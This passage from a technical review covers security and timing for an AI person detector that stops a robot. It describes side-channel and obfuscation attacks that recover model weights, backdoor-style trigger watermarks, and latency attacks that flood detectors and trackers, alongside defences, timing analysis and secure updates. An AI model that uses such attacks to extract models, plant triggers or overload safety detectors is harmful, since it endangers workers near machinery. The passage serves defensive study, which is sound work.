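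Using more secret arrows helps, but it gives the TEE more correcting to do. With 512 of them, a copied language classifier agreed with the original on only 48.05% of inputs, about what guessing gives when there are two possible answers. The attack still recovered 99.98% of the hidden order, which a better attack might exploit. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026) presented a general attack on this family of disguises and two new building blocks meant to resist it. Given the history, a manufacturer would be wise to let other groups attack these building blocks before relying on them.

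### Physical attacks on the TEE itself

All of these splitting schemes assume that the TEE is secure, but Oesch and colleagues cite two attacks that broke TEEs. CLKSCREW (2017) broke TrustZone, and Plundervolt (2020) broke SGX, Intel's TEE. Both used software to misuse the processor's power-management controls and cause computing errors.

CLKSCREW is the more relevant result for embedded products because TrustZone is common in them, whereas SGX is found in Intel's desktop and server processors. Both attacks concern particular older chips and do not show that a current one is vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues measured speed on SGX, so a manufacturer of Arm-based cameras cannot adopt their figures. Oesch and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a TEE protects a captured device to list which physical attacks they tested, which they mitigated and which they left out.

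### Masking and shuffling

The classic protection against a probe is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. The weight 3 might become 200 and 59, which add up to 3 modulo 256. The chip draws new shares each time and computes on them separately, so the signal from either share alone is unrelated to the weight. Addition and multiplication by a known number both work well on shares. Activation functions need special circuits, and one unprotected step can leak the secret even if every other step is masked.

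Oesch and colleagues cite figures in which masking multiplies a design's area-delay (chip area multiplied by computing time) by 4.7 to 5.4, equivalent to needing about five times the circuitry at the same speed. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise a 2024 survey of AI on microcontrollers that describes masking as infeasible on such small chips.

Shuffling changes the order in which the chip handles values without changing the values themselves. Narkthong and Xu (2025), in *PermuteV*, built this into a small open-source processor core. The core runs the steps of a loop in random order within blocks of four or eight, starting from a random position. As a result, an attacker who averages thousands of recordings mixes different weights together.

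Recovering each of 16 weights from the unprotected core took between 22 and about 1,100 measurements. On the shuffled core, a realistic attacker recovered only the first weight, even with a million measurements. Shuffling added 4 to 6% to the core's logic and almost no delay. Two masked accelerators that Narkthong and Xu list for comparison needed 173% and 436% more logic than their unmasked versions.

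The PermuteV tests used the standard correlation attack, not one designed to defeat shuffling. Oesch and colleagues point to work that recovers the shuffled order from a chip's emissions, which lets an attacker put the measurements back in sequence. PermuteV's low overhead makes it attractive, but it has not yet been tested against that kind of attack. It also requires a change to the processor, so it cannot help products already on sale.

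### Training a network to leak less

Kurian and colleagues wanted a protection for Google's Edge TPU, whose circuits and firmware a product maker cannot change. They trained several versions of each layer to differ from one another while keeping every combination accurate. The device then picks a version of each layer at random for every inference, so *V* versions of each of *L* layers give *V*ᴸ possible networks.

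The leakage test described earlier compares average signals for fixed and random inputs. Switching versions leaves the difference between the averages alone but adds variation, which lowers the score *t*:

*t* ≤ *K* / √[*A* × (*V* − 1)/*V* × *d*² + *B*]

Here *d* is the smallest distance between two versions, and *K*, *A* and *B* depend on the hardware. Making the versions more different therefore helps without limit in theory, while adding more versions brings diminishing returns.

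In a small network with two versions per layer, the second layer's score fell from 312 to 101. The first layer's score barely changed, from 155 to 152, because its signal depends mostly on the input, which this method does not hide. A more extreme set-up with eight versions brought most of the second layer's signal below the usual threshold of 4.5. However, the second layer's peak stayed slightly above that threshold, and the first layer still reached 42.

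That last result looks better than it is, because the extreme set-up was tested with 20,000 recordings instead of 100,000, and the score grows with the square root of the number of recordings. With 100,000, a score of 4.5 would have become about 10. Attackers on other chips have used hundreds of thousands of recordings for one weight.

The protection also makes the model much slower. The Edge TPU cannot use a random choice to decide which calculations to skip, so for image layers it computes every version and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Protecting only the first two layers of an EfficientNet model raised the time per image from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one, so the protected model would have to drop about half the frames. A walking person moves another 7 centimetres during the extra delay.

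### Rearranging a network without changing its function

A cheaper idea uses the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Take a layer followed by ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and then a second layer:

*h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), *z* = *Vh* + *c*

Let *P* reorder the neurons and let *D* multiply each one by a positive number. Replace the weights with

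*W*′ = *DPW*, *b*′ = *DPb*, *V*′ = *VP*ᵀ*D*⁻¹

The hidden values become *DPh*, because ReLU treats a positive multiple of a number just as it treats the number. The second layer then reverses both changes, and *z* stays the same. In this example, with *c* = 0, the two neurons swap places and their values grow by factors of 2 and 4:

| | Original | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights *W* | 2, −1 | −2, 8 |
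| Constants *b* | 1, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Hidden values for *x* = 2 | 5, 2 | 4, 20 |
| Second-layer weights *V* | 3, 5 | 2.5, 0.75 |
| Output *z* | 15 + 10 = 25 | 10 + 15 = 25 |

A device could draw a new *P* and *D* at every start-up, or even for every inference, to stop an attacker from averaging many measurements of the same numbers. The chip maker NXP described this in a patent application published in 2024, according to Oesch and colleagues.

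The method cannot stop a printed pattern that hides a person from the original network, because every rearranged variant gives the same answer as the original to every picture. For the same reason, it cannot stop an attacker from training an imitation on the device's answers. If the weights change only at start-up, an attacker also has time to take millions of measurements before the next start-up. And anyone who can read the rearranged weights and knows the public model behind them can try to undo the changes by comparing directions, as ArrowMatch did.

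The method can also damage a network. Some networks use ReLU6, which also cuts off values above 6, so the hidden value 20 in the example would become 6 and the output would drop from 25 to 14.5. Rounding to 8 bits causes smaller differences. Oesch and colleagues consider it still an open question whether the method adds anything useful to masking and shuffling.

### Locked models and watermarks

A hardware-locked model works properly only with a secret key in the device. Huang and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which keeps 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware; without them, the model is only 10% accurate. Another lock, HPNN, proved weaker than its design suggested when researchers recovered information about its key from the locked weights, the network's structure and the scores the model returned, without reading the key itself. Even if a lock is sound, an attacker who keeps the device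 can still query the model.

Watermarks help owners identify stolen models after a theft. The owner alters the model so that it gives a chosen answer to a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture, and later tests a suspect product with that trigger. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that app stores could use to mark models in finished apps. It worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. Accuracy on ordinary inputs could fall by up to 12.76% when the tool had no list of the model's labels.

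A watermark can identify a stolen model only if the owner has access to that model, and it cannot prevent someone from using the model privately. If all devices share one watermark, the owner cannot tell which device a model leaked from, so tracing a leak requires a different watermark for each device.

A more serious objection for a safety function is that a trigger watermark is a backdoor that the owner planted. THEMIS uses backdoor algorithms to create its watermark. The maker of the camera unit would have to show that nobody can use the trigger to stop the unit from detecting a person. A watermark hidden in the weights avoids this problem, but the owner has to read the suspected copy's weights to check for it.

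### Tamper sensors and attestation of the accelerator

Some reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) include voltage and temperature sensors and can erase their keys when they detect tampering. The sensors can cause false alarms, like the tamper alarm described earlier, and erasing the keys protects only data that can't be read without them. A designer who encrypts the chip's configuration but loads the weights separately from external memory leaves the weights unprotected. In 2020, the Starbleed attack fully broke the configuration encryption of two older Xilinx chip families using only the normal configuration interface.

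Attestation has a similar gap, because a signed report on the main processor's software contains no evidence about the accelerator, where the model runs. Microsoft warns that an unprotected accelerator path may let a privileged program read or change decrypted weights, and that the owner must also trust the accelerator's drivers. Oesch and colleagues want the report to cover both the processor and the accelerator, and the link between them to be authenticated. Rearranging the weights at run time complicates this because each rearrangement changes the model's fingerprint. The verifier would have to approve the original model and the code that rearranges it.

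Because a device can change after passing the check, Microsoft recommends treating the release of weights and keys as a lease that expires unless fresh evidence arrives. A network failure could cause the lease to expire, which again raises the question of what an unverified device should be allowed to keep doing.

### Attacks that most defences ignore

Nearly all the measures above protect the model from being copied, which fits the bias towards theft that Tsiatsikas and colleagues found in defence papers. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' survey of phones gives model theft as the only kind of attack that the 19 TEE designs it lists mitigate, although a few of them also check for tampering.

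Secrecy does make a misleading pattern harder to design, but a perfectly protected model can still fail to recognise someone in an unusual jacket.

### Planning to lose a device

Oesch and colleagues advise manufacturers to assume that an attacker will extract something from a captured unit, and to limit its value to the attacker. The simplest step is to give each unit its own key, provided that each key gives access only to what its unit needs and none can sign software for other units. This mostly adds administrative work, since the factory has to load and record a different key for every unit.

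Giving units different models is harder to do well, and in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' experiments many attacks developed against one model still succeeded against another. A manufacturer can vary the starting point of training, the data or the network's structure, but networks trained separately often share weaknesses. Researchers have designed methods for training networks to fail differently, but these were meant for groups of networks that vote on each answer. Nobody has established that they protect a fleet in which each unit runs only one network.

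The benefit probably also shrinks with each unit the attacker buys, so Oesch and colleagues want results reported against the number of captured devices. With more variants, the attacker would have to buy more units, but the manufacturer would also have to do more testing, because a safety test of one person detector is weak evidence about another with different weights.

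## Timing analysis and measurement: meeting deadlines on shared chips

Most of the protections just described slow a model down. How much delay a product can tolerate depends on its slowest response, which may not be apparent from the average. Suppose the camera unit usually processes a frame in 20 milliseconds (ms) but takes 220 ms once in a thousand frames. The average is only 20.2 ms, but at 30 frames a second a slow frame occurs about every 33 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 32 centimetres during the extra 200 ms.

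Engineers call a deadline hard if a late result counts as a failure, and soft if it is only less useful. The stop signal has a hard deadline, while a screen showing how many people are in the building has a soft one. Jitter is the variation in response time from one run to the next. Slack is the time between the result and the deadline, so negative slack means a missed deadline. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers report slack as well as slowdown factors. A tenfold slowdown of a one-millisecond step may be harmless, but a 20% slowdown of a whole system with no slack makes it miss its deadline.

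### From milliseconds to metres

The traditional formula for the distance between the edge of a detection zone and the hazard is

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Here *K* is the speed of approach, *T* the total response time and *C* a fixed allowance, mainly for how far someone can reach in before the device reacts. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 keeps the first part and splits the allowance in two, as Pilz explains:

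*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*_DS + *Z*

*D*_DS covers reaching past the safeguard, and *Z* covers measurement errors and similar uncertainties. *T* ends only when the robot is safe, so it includes braking. An illustrative budget for the robot cell might be:

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | 33 ms |
| Capturing and transferring the image | 27 ms |
| Processing the image | 33 ms |
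| Robot controller | 10 ms |
| Braking | 280 ms |
| Total | 383 ms |

At 1.6 metres a second, a delay of 383 ms requires a distance of 0.61 metres plus the allowances. Another 80 ms of processing adds 0.13 metres.

The allowances can be larger than that. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) applies the new formula to a camera system mounted above a robot. If the system reliably detects only objects 200 mm across, roughly a human body, the allowances total 1.10 metres, most of it for an outstretched arm. If it detects objects of 55 mm, enough for an upper arm, they total 0.49 metres. With a 383 ms response, the total distance is then 1.71 or 1.11 metres. Detecting arms therefore saves about 0.6 metres, as much as the entire response time adds, so a manufacturer could reasonably accept a slower model that can detect them.

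The ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling from the calculation. Its list of safeguards includes devices that use stereo vision or reference patterns, but not detectors trained on examples. It defines a device's response time as a maximum, whereas Pilz explains that people measuring *T* on a finished machine use the highest of ten measurements. Ten runs may be enough for brakes that behave much the same each time, but they have about a 90% chance of missing a software delay that occurs in one run out of a hundred.

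### Calculating the longest response

Several programs usually share the processor in a camera unit. For a single processor core on which urgent tasks immediately interrupt less urgent ones, the standard equation for a task's longest response time *R* is

*R* = *E* + Σ ⌈*R*/*P*ⱼ⌉ × *E*ⱼ

*E* is the task's own worst-case execution time. The sum covers every task *j* with a higher priority, which starts once every *P*ⱼ milliseconds and runs for at most *E*ⱼ each time. The brackets mean rounding up. Because *R* appears on both sides, engineers begin with *R* = *E* and recalculate until *R* stops changing.

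| Task, highest priority first | Starts every | Longest execution |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the robot controller | 5 ms | 1 ms |
| Self-tests | 20 ms | 5 ms |
| Person detection | 33 ms | 12 ms |

For person detection, the first recalculation gives 12 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 20 ms. The next ones give 21, 27 and 28 ms, after which the value stops changing. The detector therefore meets its 33 ms deadline even if everything happens at the worst moment. But if competition for memory stretches the self-tests by 3 ms, from 5 to 8 ms, the result rises by 7 ms to 35 ms and the detector can miss its deadline.

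### Why AI chips defeat the calculation

The equation requires a reliable upper bound on each task's running time, whatever else the chip is doing, and this is hard to get on a chip with a graphics processor. NVIDIA does not publish the full rules by which its graphics processors schedule competing programs, so analysts have to infer them from experiments, and a driver update may change them. Work for the graphics processor also has to pass through the main processor first. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, a 2025 study of several vision models running at once, found that processes blocked one another as they competed for both processors.

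Memory is another shared resource. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (Swami and Chougule, 2026) reports run times for MobileNetV2, a small image network, on a Jetson Orin Nano while other programs used the device's memory or storage. The fourth column of the table gives the time within which 99% of runs finished, averaged over repeated sessions.

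| Processor | Competing load | Mean | 99th percentile | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | None | 1.23 ms | 1.28 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Graphics processor | Light memory use | 1.47 ms | 1.61 ms | 6.79 ms |
| Graphics processor | Writing to storage | 1.49 ms | 2.32 ms | 2.88 ms |
| Main processor | None | 171 ms | 220 ms | 250 ms |
| Main processor | Light memory use | 178 ms | 209 ms | 265 ms |

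Light memory use raised the graphics processor's mean run time by only 20%, but the slowest run took more than five times the undisturbed mean. Part of that gap may come from the larger number of runs, 2,000 against 500 undisturbed. Even the slowest run, at 6.79 ms, would fit easily into the camera unit's budget. The main processor would be too slow with or without competition.

The same experiment raises doubts about the measurements. Swami and Chougule also timed each inference from outside, by having the board change the voltage on a pin and recording the changes with a separate instrument. In each of three sessions with heavy storage use, the board's log showed all 100 inferences finishing normally. The instrument should have recorded 200 changes per session, but it recorded 2, 122 and none. The researchers could not tell whether the board or the recording equipment was at fault. A safety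 function's timing depends on when the signal on the output wire changes, so a manufacturer should measure it there.

Larger models leave much less time to spare before a deadline. π0.5, a robot-control model, took 310 ms to run on a Jetson Orin and 127 ms on the newer Jetson Thor, according to *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026). A person walks about half a metre in 310 ms, so a robot that relies on such a model to plan its movements needs something faster to stop it.

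### Heat

Chips slow their clocks to avoid overheating, and the effect can take a while to appear. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports tests of image-description models running on a Raspberry Pi. After 14 to 17 minutes, the main processor reached its temperature limit and its output fell by about 24%. A ten-minute bench test would have missed the slowdown. A separate neural accelerator on the same computer stayed around 54 °C and kept its speed. The study's Jetson module stayed below about 65 °C.

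A Jetson can overheat too, in harsher conditions. *ThermE* (2026) describes a test of a Jetson AGX Orin running a language model at 48 °C. The built-in protection began reducing the clock speed, in steps, only after most of the thermal margin was gone. The main and graphics processors share their cooling, so a busy program on one can slow a program on the other even if the two share no data.

### Steps whose length depends on the picture

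A network of fixed size does the same number of multiplications for an empty floor as for a crowd. The steps after it may not. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then run non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) approximates the time for *n* candidate boxes as

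*T*_NMS = *T*_base if *n* ≤ *N*, and *a* × *n*² if *n* > *N*

*N* and *a* depend on the hardware. Above the threshold, ten times as many boxes take a hundred times as long. *Overload* (2023) explains that researchers had paid little attention to this because they tested on clean pictures and powerful graphics processors, where the step takes negligible time.

Tracking has a similar problem. A tracker links the people detected in one frame to those in the next by comparing every existing track with every new box, so 20 tracks and 5 boxes require 100 comparisons.

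### Three ways to estimate a worst case

Static analysis calculates an upper bound on a program's running time without running it. It examines every path through the code and adds up the longest possible time for each step, using a detailed model of the processor. If the model is correct, no run can exceed the bound. This works well for a simple microcontroller running a fixed network, but is far less useful for a chip whose maker keeps the scheduling rules secret. The bound may also be too high to be useful if the analysis must treat every memory access as the slowest possible.

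Measurement works on any chip and includes undocumented effects. The engineer takes the longest time observed and adds a safety margin, usually chosen by judgement. However, the tests may never produce the worst combination of load, heat and input. If *n* independent runs contain no missed deadline, the miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A camera that processes 2.6 million frames a day would need about three days without a miss to support a claim of fewer than one miss a day. But consecutive frames are not independent, because they share the same temperature and load, so three days without a miss in a cool laboratory would be weak evidence about the miss rate in a foundry in August.

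Statistical extrapolation tries to go beyond the longest time observed. The engineer takes the slowest run from each block of, say, a thousand, and fits a curve to these maxima:

*G*(*x*) = exp(−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

This is the probability that the slowest run in a block takes no longer than *x*. The parameters μ, σ and ξ set the curve's position, its spread and how quickly extreme times become rare. The engineer can use them to estimate a time that only one run in a billion would exceed, without performing a billion runs.

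The calculation assumes that the product will behave as it did in the tests, which may not be true. In one of Swami and Chougule's five sessions with light memory use, the main processor settled at about 198 ms per picture and never exceeded 206 ms. A curve fitted to that session alone would make much longer times look extremely unlikely, yet another session under the same load included a run of 265 ms. Extrapolation is therefore most convincing for chips whose sources of delay are already understood, and static analysis also has the best chance of working on those chips.

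### Inputs designed to slow a model

An attacker can exploit the variable steps by altering an image so that the detector reports many objects that aren't there. This is called a latency attack. In their survey, Gu, Gao and colleagues cite a tenfold increase in the processing time for one image.

*Latency NMS Attacks* later re-examined four attacks on NMS and found that they did not produce the claimed delays in realistic deployments or transfer to other models. All three defences it tested worked. According to the survey, the attacks fell short partly because detectors limit how many boxes they pass to NMS, to 25,000 in the popular detector YOLOv5 and 8,000 in its later version, YOLOv8.

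But the re-examination used budgets of 100 to 500 ms to judge delays. A robot cell that allows 33 ms to process an image has a stricter limit, and a person walks 0.8 metres in half a second. The failure to transfer is also less reassuring for products whose model file anyone can copy.

Attacks on the tracker are harder to dismiss. In the SlowTrack attack, false objects in each frame keep earlier false tracks alive, so the number of tracks grows even if the detector limits the boxes per frame. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured its effects in *TrackShield*, using pedestrian videos on a Jetson AGX Orin. On one video, the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,678, the tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 ms, and whole-frame processing took about four and a half times as long. The effects were similar on five other videos, but the attack had hardly any effect on a seventh,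 which was already crowded.

The attack could change the pictures by any amount. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using the same type of board and three detectors that do not need NMS. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, processing with ByteTrack, a common tracker, took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and missed no 33 ms deadlines. With changes of up to 32 levels and a slower tracker, processing took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. The detectors' own speed stayed constant.

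In both experiments, the attacker changes the picture digitally, between the camera and the detector. Someone with that much access to the camera unit could replace the live picture with one of an empty cell. Physical attacks would be more worrying because they need no access to the electronics. The survey cites an attack that used a projector to create false objects and caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds. It reportedly led to collisions in 97% of simulated drives, but a simulation does not establish how often the attack would work on a real road or factory floor.

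### Limiting the work in each frame

The most direct remedy is to limit the work that a frame can cause, and the limit has to come before the expensive step. Gu, Gao and colleagues point out that a common setting in YOLO software limits the number of boxes that leave NMS, which helps the tracker but doesn't shorten NMS itself.

TrackShield limits the number of tracks and boxes before the tracker compares them, which capped comparisons at 564 per frame in the main test. It also deletes suspicious tracks when the workload stays abnormal.

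| Set-up on the Jetson AGX Orin | Mean tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, comparison limits only | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full defence | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The tracker stayed within the comparison limits in every frame, but most frames took more than 50 ms because the tracks it kept also required other processing. Reliably meeting a deadline therefore requires a bound on the total response time, not just on one step.

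For a safety function, the full defence has a more serious flaw. While it is deleting suspicious tracks, it also deletes every new one, including that of a person who has just entered the robot cell. Gu and colleagues state that the defence preserves speed under attack, not accuracy. The simpler limit in the TrackFlood study also discards genuine detections. With one detector, the setting that almost eliminated the slowdown admitted only 42% of the genuine detections in normal pictures.

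The camera unit can avoid this trade-off by stopping the robot when the limit is reached instead of discarding the excess boxes. A cell built for one worker should not contain forty people. With this design, an attacker could halt production but could not use an overload to hide someone.

### Reserving memory and processor time

Where a detector shares a chip with other programs, a designer can give each processor core a budget of memory accesses per millisecond and pause any core that exceeds it. This makes the detector's execution time more predictable, but wastes capacity when the detector does not need its share. These budgets are also hard to enforce on a graphics processor, which can make huge numbers of memory requests at once.

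A designer can also divide the graphics processor itself. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) compares several methods on Jetson Orin boards. Only one of the methods could restrict how much of the processor a program uses. The researchers moved from the small Orin Nano to a larger board so that power would not limit the results. Programs with separate parts of the processor would still share the power supply on the smaller board, and they share the cooling on both boards.

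The simplest arrangement is to dedicate a chip to the safety decision. This requires more hardware but removes most of the contention for shared resources that the timing analysis would otherwise have to cover.

### Time-outs and early exits

A time-out limits how long the system waits for a result, even when the model's worst-case execution time is unknown. A separate timer starts when the sensor captures a frame. If no valid result arrives in time, a simple controller withdraws the signal that the cell is clear, and the robot stops. The manufacturer can then use the time-out in the distance formula instead of the model's worst-case execution time, provided that the timer and controller do not depend on the chip that runs the model.

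The software must distinguish an image with no result from an image with no people. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe YOLO software that abandons the remaining images in a batch when it reaches a time limit. If the next program treats an abandoned image as one with no detections, the cell will look empty even if someone is in it.

A time-out that expires too often makes the machine unusable. Even with TrackShield's full defence, 0.7% of frames exceeded 50 ms under attack. At 25 frames a second, a 50 ms time-out would therefore stop the robot about every six seconds. Allowing one missed frame before stopping would reduce the number of stops but would add one frame to the response time. At 30 frames a second, this adds about 5 centimetres to the safety distance. The allowance helps only if slow frames are isolated, so the longest run of consecutive misses matters.

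Early-exit models have several output points, so they can finish processing an easy picture after a few layers. This reduces the average time but not the worst case, because a difficult picture still passes through every layer. Attackers can make ordinary pictures difficult. The survey describes DeepSloth, an attack that removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of early exits.

An early exit could still be useful in a robot cell if an early "person" result stops the robot at once, but a "no person" result counts only after the full network has run. A mistaken early result then causes a needless stop, not an injury. The time budget still has to allow for the full network.

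### The time cost of encryption and integrity checks

Security checks affect the safety distance only if they add delay between capturing an image and braking. At the speed Nayan and colleagues measured on a Pixel 6 phone, decrypting a 4-megabyte model would take 80 ms. That delay hardly matters at startup. But if the protected memory is too small to hold the model and the unit has to decrypt it again for every frame, the delay adds 13 centimetres to the safety distance, unless dedicated hardware speeds up decryption.

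The unit can check for corrupted weights in stages. In the three-task example, each self-test could check one hundredth of the model file, which would cover the whole file every two seconds. If this adds 1 ms to each self-test, the detector's longest response rises from 28 to 30 ms, still within its deadline. However, a corrupted weight could remain in use for up to two seconds, or longer if a self-test runs late. Checking the whole file before each frame would avoid this delay but might not fit in 33 ms.

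Authenticating the signal to the robot controller adds time at both ends. The message is short, so the delay should be small, but it counts towards *T*, and the manufacturer has to measure it with the other programs running and the chip hot. Remote attestation needs a reply from a server, and no analysis of the chip can bound the network delay. The unit therefore has to complete that check before the robot starts or in the background, and must not wait for it between a camera frame and the decision to stop.

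## Operation without a connection: updates, revocation and monitoring

The camera unit decides locally whether to stop the robot, so a network failure does not delay the stop signal. But a server usually supplies the unit with the correct time, delivers security fixes, revokes stolen keys and collects evidence that the model is getting worse.

The longer the outage, the more of this work the unit must do itself. In an outage of a few minutes, it only has to store its log entries and send them later. In an outage of several months, it misses fixes and its log storage may fill up. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about ten minutes a year, which rarely matters, but a flat backup battery can reset the date to the year of manufacture. A unit that never connects depends on technicians for all of this work.

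### Stopping and carrying on

An isolated unit can monitor its temperature, memory errors and response times, and run the model on a stored test image with a known answer. If a check fails, the unit withdraws the signal that the cell is clear, and the robot stops. The unit should keep the log entries from around each stop and overwrite routine entries first when storage runs out.

Aircraft in flight and ventilators that keep patients breathing cannot simply stop, so they need a simpler controller that can take over from the AI. On a ventilator, this controller could hold a fixed breathing rate and sound an alarm to call a nurse. It also has to work without a network connection.

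Microsoft advises running risky AI operations only on hardware that can protect the assets and provide acceptable evidence of its state, and otherwise deferring or rechecking them. Deferral is workable for a robot that can wait for a technician, but not for a ventilator that a patient needs to breathe. The ventilator's maker could instead apply the rule only to new software and the release of secrets, and let the approved software already on the machine keep running.

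### A signed update, step by step

Suppose the camera unit runs version 7 of its software, and a technician brings version 8 on a USB stick. A careful design installs it as follows:

1. The unit reads the manifest, a small file that describes the update. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, define a manifest for small connected devices. It lists where to find the new code or data, which devices it suits and the cryptographic information that protects it.
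2. The unit checks the manifest's signature, then calculates a fingerprint of each new file and compares it with the one in the manifest.
3. It compares the version number with a counter in the hardware that can only go up, and rejects anything lower.
4. It writes version 8 to a spare area of storage and leaves version 7 intact.
5. It restarts in version 8 on trial, with the robot stopped. A separate timer restarts it in version 7 unless version 8 passes its tests in time.
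6. If the tests succeed, the unit makes version 8 permanent and raises the counter to 8.

The order of the last two steps matters. If the unit raised the counter before the trial and version 8 then crashed, it would reject version 7 as too old and have no working software left.

Some devices don't have room for two copies of their software. Uptane, a standard for software updates in vehicles, allows a small controller to overwrite its software directly, but recommends first saving a backup elsewhere, for example on the computer that manages the vehicle's updates. It also suggests waiting until conditions are safe, such as when the car is parked.

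An AI model works only with matching preprocessing. If version 8 of the model requires brightness values from 0 to 1 and version 7 of the preprocessing supplies values from 0 to 255, the unit may overlook people even though both files have valid signatures. The manifest should therefore cover the model, the preprocessing and the detection threshold together, and the trial should include test pictures that pass through all three.

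### Old versions, withheld updates and wrong clocks

A signature shows who released a file, but not whether a newer one exists. An attacker can exploit this without breaking any cryptography. The Update Framework is a general design for secure updates, on which Uptane builds. The Update Framework's *Security* lists the main attacks, which the two designs counter with checks like these:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Check that counters it |
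|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Offers an old, genuine version with a known flaw | The version number must not go down |
| Freeze | Keeps presenting old files as the latest | Signed release information must not have expired |
| Mix-and-match | Combines genuine files that do not belong together | One signed list gives the version of every file description |
| Fast-forward | Raises version numbers so far that genuine updates look old | After a key change, the device deletes its old version records |
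| Endless data | Sends data until storage is full | The device limits the length of each download |

Both designs divide the signing among four roles. The targets role signs the description of each file, and the snapshot role signs the list of descriptions that belong together. The timestamp role regularly signs a short statement of what is current. The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles may use. A device accepts new release information only if

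*v*_new ≥ *v*_stored and *t*_now < *t*_expiry

where *v* is a version number and *t* a time. The second condition fails if the clock is wrong. Suppose an attacker has a copy of release information that expired on 8 March, and the real date is 20 June. If the device's clock shows 5 March, the device accepts the old information and misses every fix since. If the clock shows a date in 2035, the device rejects all genuine updates as expired.

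Uptane's deployment guide therefore calls for a secure source of time and advises against GPS, because attackers often fake its unprotected civilian signal. Controllers also reject any time earlier than one they have already accepted from the same signer, which prevents an attacker from turning the clock back. However, a device that has been offline for months still cannot tell the current date.

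The expiry period limits how long an attacker can hide an update. If the period is one week, a device that receives only old information detects the problem within a week. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signed statements by far the most controversial part of The Update Framework and describes the threat they address as pretty narrow. They are even less useful to a camera unit that a technician visits twice a year, because its release information is nearly always out of date and the unit cannot distinguish an attack from normal isolation. Expiry should only restrict which updates such a unit accepts, because stopping the installed software as well would shut down the robot during every long outage.

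Uptane helps protect vehicles against a hacked update server by using two repositories. People sign the files in one repository with keys kept offline, while an automated server, the director, chooses the files for each vehicle. A controller that performs all the checks installs a file only if both repositories describe it identically. Weaker controllers may check only the director's signature, so anyone who steals that key and can reach the vehicle's internal network can install malicious software on them.

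In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues tested the design mathematically, concentrating on these weaker controllers. They combined eight security properties with nine kinds of attacker and had software search each of the 72 combinations for an attack. The search finished in 69 cases and found the five known weaknesses and six new ones, which let attackers block updates or cause vehicles to install the wrong ones. Uptane's standards body confirmed the new findings and suggested changes to the documents. The analysis concerned the written design, so a manufacturer's code could contain further errors.

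### Why a revoked key can still work

To revoke a key, the manufacturer issues a new list of valid keys. In Uptane, the manufacturer must sign this list with a required number of the old root keys and a required number of the new ones, so that a thief with a single key cannot replace the list. A device that has missed several lists checks them in order, each against the one before.

A device keeps accepting a revoked key until it receives the new key list. Suppose a thief steals a camera manufacturer's software signing key in January and the manufacturer revokes it the next day. A camera that next receives an update in June will accept the thief's software for about five months. Uptane lists long periods offline, and the key changes that vehicles miss during them, among the obstacles to its scheme. A controller that checks only the director's signature is worse off because it "has no truly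 secure way to invalidate a signing key", according to the deployment guide. To replace the key, the manufacturer has to send the controller a complete new software image.

Keys that expire automatically would shorten this period, but they need a reliable clock and regular renewal. Requiring signatures from several separately stored keys is more useful for an isolated device, because it makes the theft itself harder.

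Attestation is of limited use while the camera unit cannot reach a verifier. The robot controller could act as a local verifier if a technician keeps its list of approved software up to date. The chip can also check software by itself, releasing the model's key only if the software loaded at start-up has the expected fingerprint. Like the controller's list, this check still accepts an approved version after someone has found a flaw in it.

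### How long fixes take to reach devices

Many known flaws in robots have no confirmed fix for operators to install. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some manufacturers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true share for robots could be higher.

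A manufacturer can repair its own server faster than its customers' machines, as two recent cases show. Shark's robot vacuums carried certificates with excessive permissions, so a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. Shark corrected this on its servers by 20 July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything. Unitree's G1 humanoid robot had a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take it over. Unitree repaired the part of the problem on its server in July, but did not release the firmware that reportedly blocks the attack until 1 September, after a researcher had published the details. Spain's cyber security agency listed no fix for three serious flaws in another robot, Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot dog.

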